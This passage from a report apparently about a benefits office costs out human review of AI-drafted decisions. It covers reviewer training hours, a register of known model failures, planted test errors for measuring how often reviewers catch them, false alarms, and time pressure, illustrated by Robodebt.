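| Auditing the new model (300 × 20 minutes) | 100 |
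| Investigating 60 reports (20 minutes each) | 20 |
| Total | 415 |

The programme takes about 9% as long as the reviewing, not counting the pilot audit. Reviewers spend 115 of the 415 hours in training. The other 300 hours go on finding failures, preparing examples and measuring performance. An organisation that budgets only for a course would overlook this work.

Keeping the register up to date also saves time. Looking up every cited paragraph took two minutes per draft. Dropping this check for the second half of the year saves 230 hours, although reviewers still look up any paragraph used to justify a refusal. The new check applies only to drafts that involve an unusual payment, which are a fifth of the total. At two minutes each, it takes 46 hours. The net saving of 184 hours is more than the 115 hours spent auditing the new model and retraining the reviewers in July.

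The new failure affects about 69 drafts in the second half of the year. If reviewers would otherwise have caught 20% of them, a hit rate of 70% means about 35 more correct decisions. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 20%, which the office did not measure but could have by planting some errors of this type before the July session.

### What training can cost

Training can lead reviewers to flag more sound outputs. If it raised this office's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, reviewers would wrongly flag about 265 more drafts a year. Resolving these at ten minutes each would take 44 hours, and some applicants would wait longer for their money.

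Reviewers raise some false alarms because they apply a pattern where it doesn't fit. Contrasting cases are meant to prevent this. To check whether they do, the office can include drafts about people paid twice a month among its sound test drafts. If reviewers flag these more often than other sound drafts, they have learned the pattern too broadly.

Reviewers may also neglect errors outside the register. The office's tests covered only the failures it had taught. Testers could add ten errors of other kinds to each round, such as a wrong start date or a misattributed debt. Ten are too few to measure a hit rate precisely, but a drop from eight caught in spring to two in autumn would be good reason for the office to spend more time on the general routines.

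A register can grow too long to use. If each check takes two minutes and applies to every draft, 15 entries add half an hour to a 20-minute review. It isn't clear how many patterns people can keep in mind, so the office might teach the few that cause the most preventable harm and keep the others in a searchable list. Software can do some checks, such as whether a cited paragraph exists, but reviewers then need to know what it doesn't cover.

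Finally, reviewers need time to use what they have learned. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices that employees were supposed to review. According to the EDPS, internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. If the benefits office adds four minutes of checks to each draft but still expects 30 drafts in ten hours, its reviewers will have to skip some checks or work faster on everything else.
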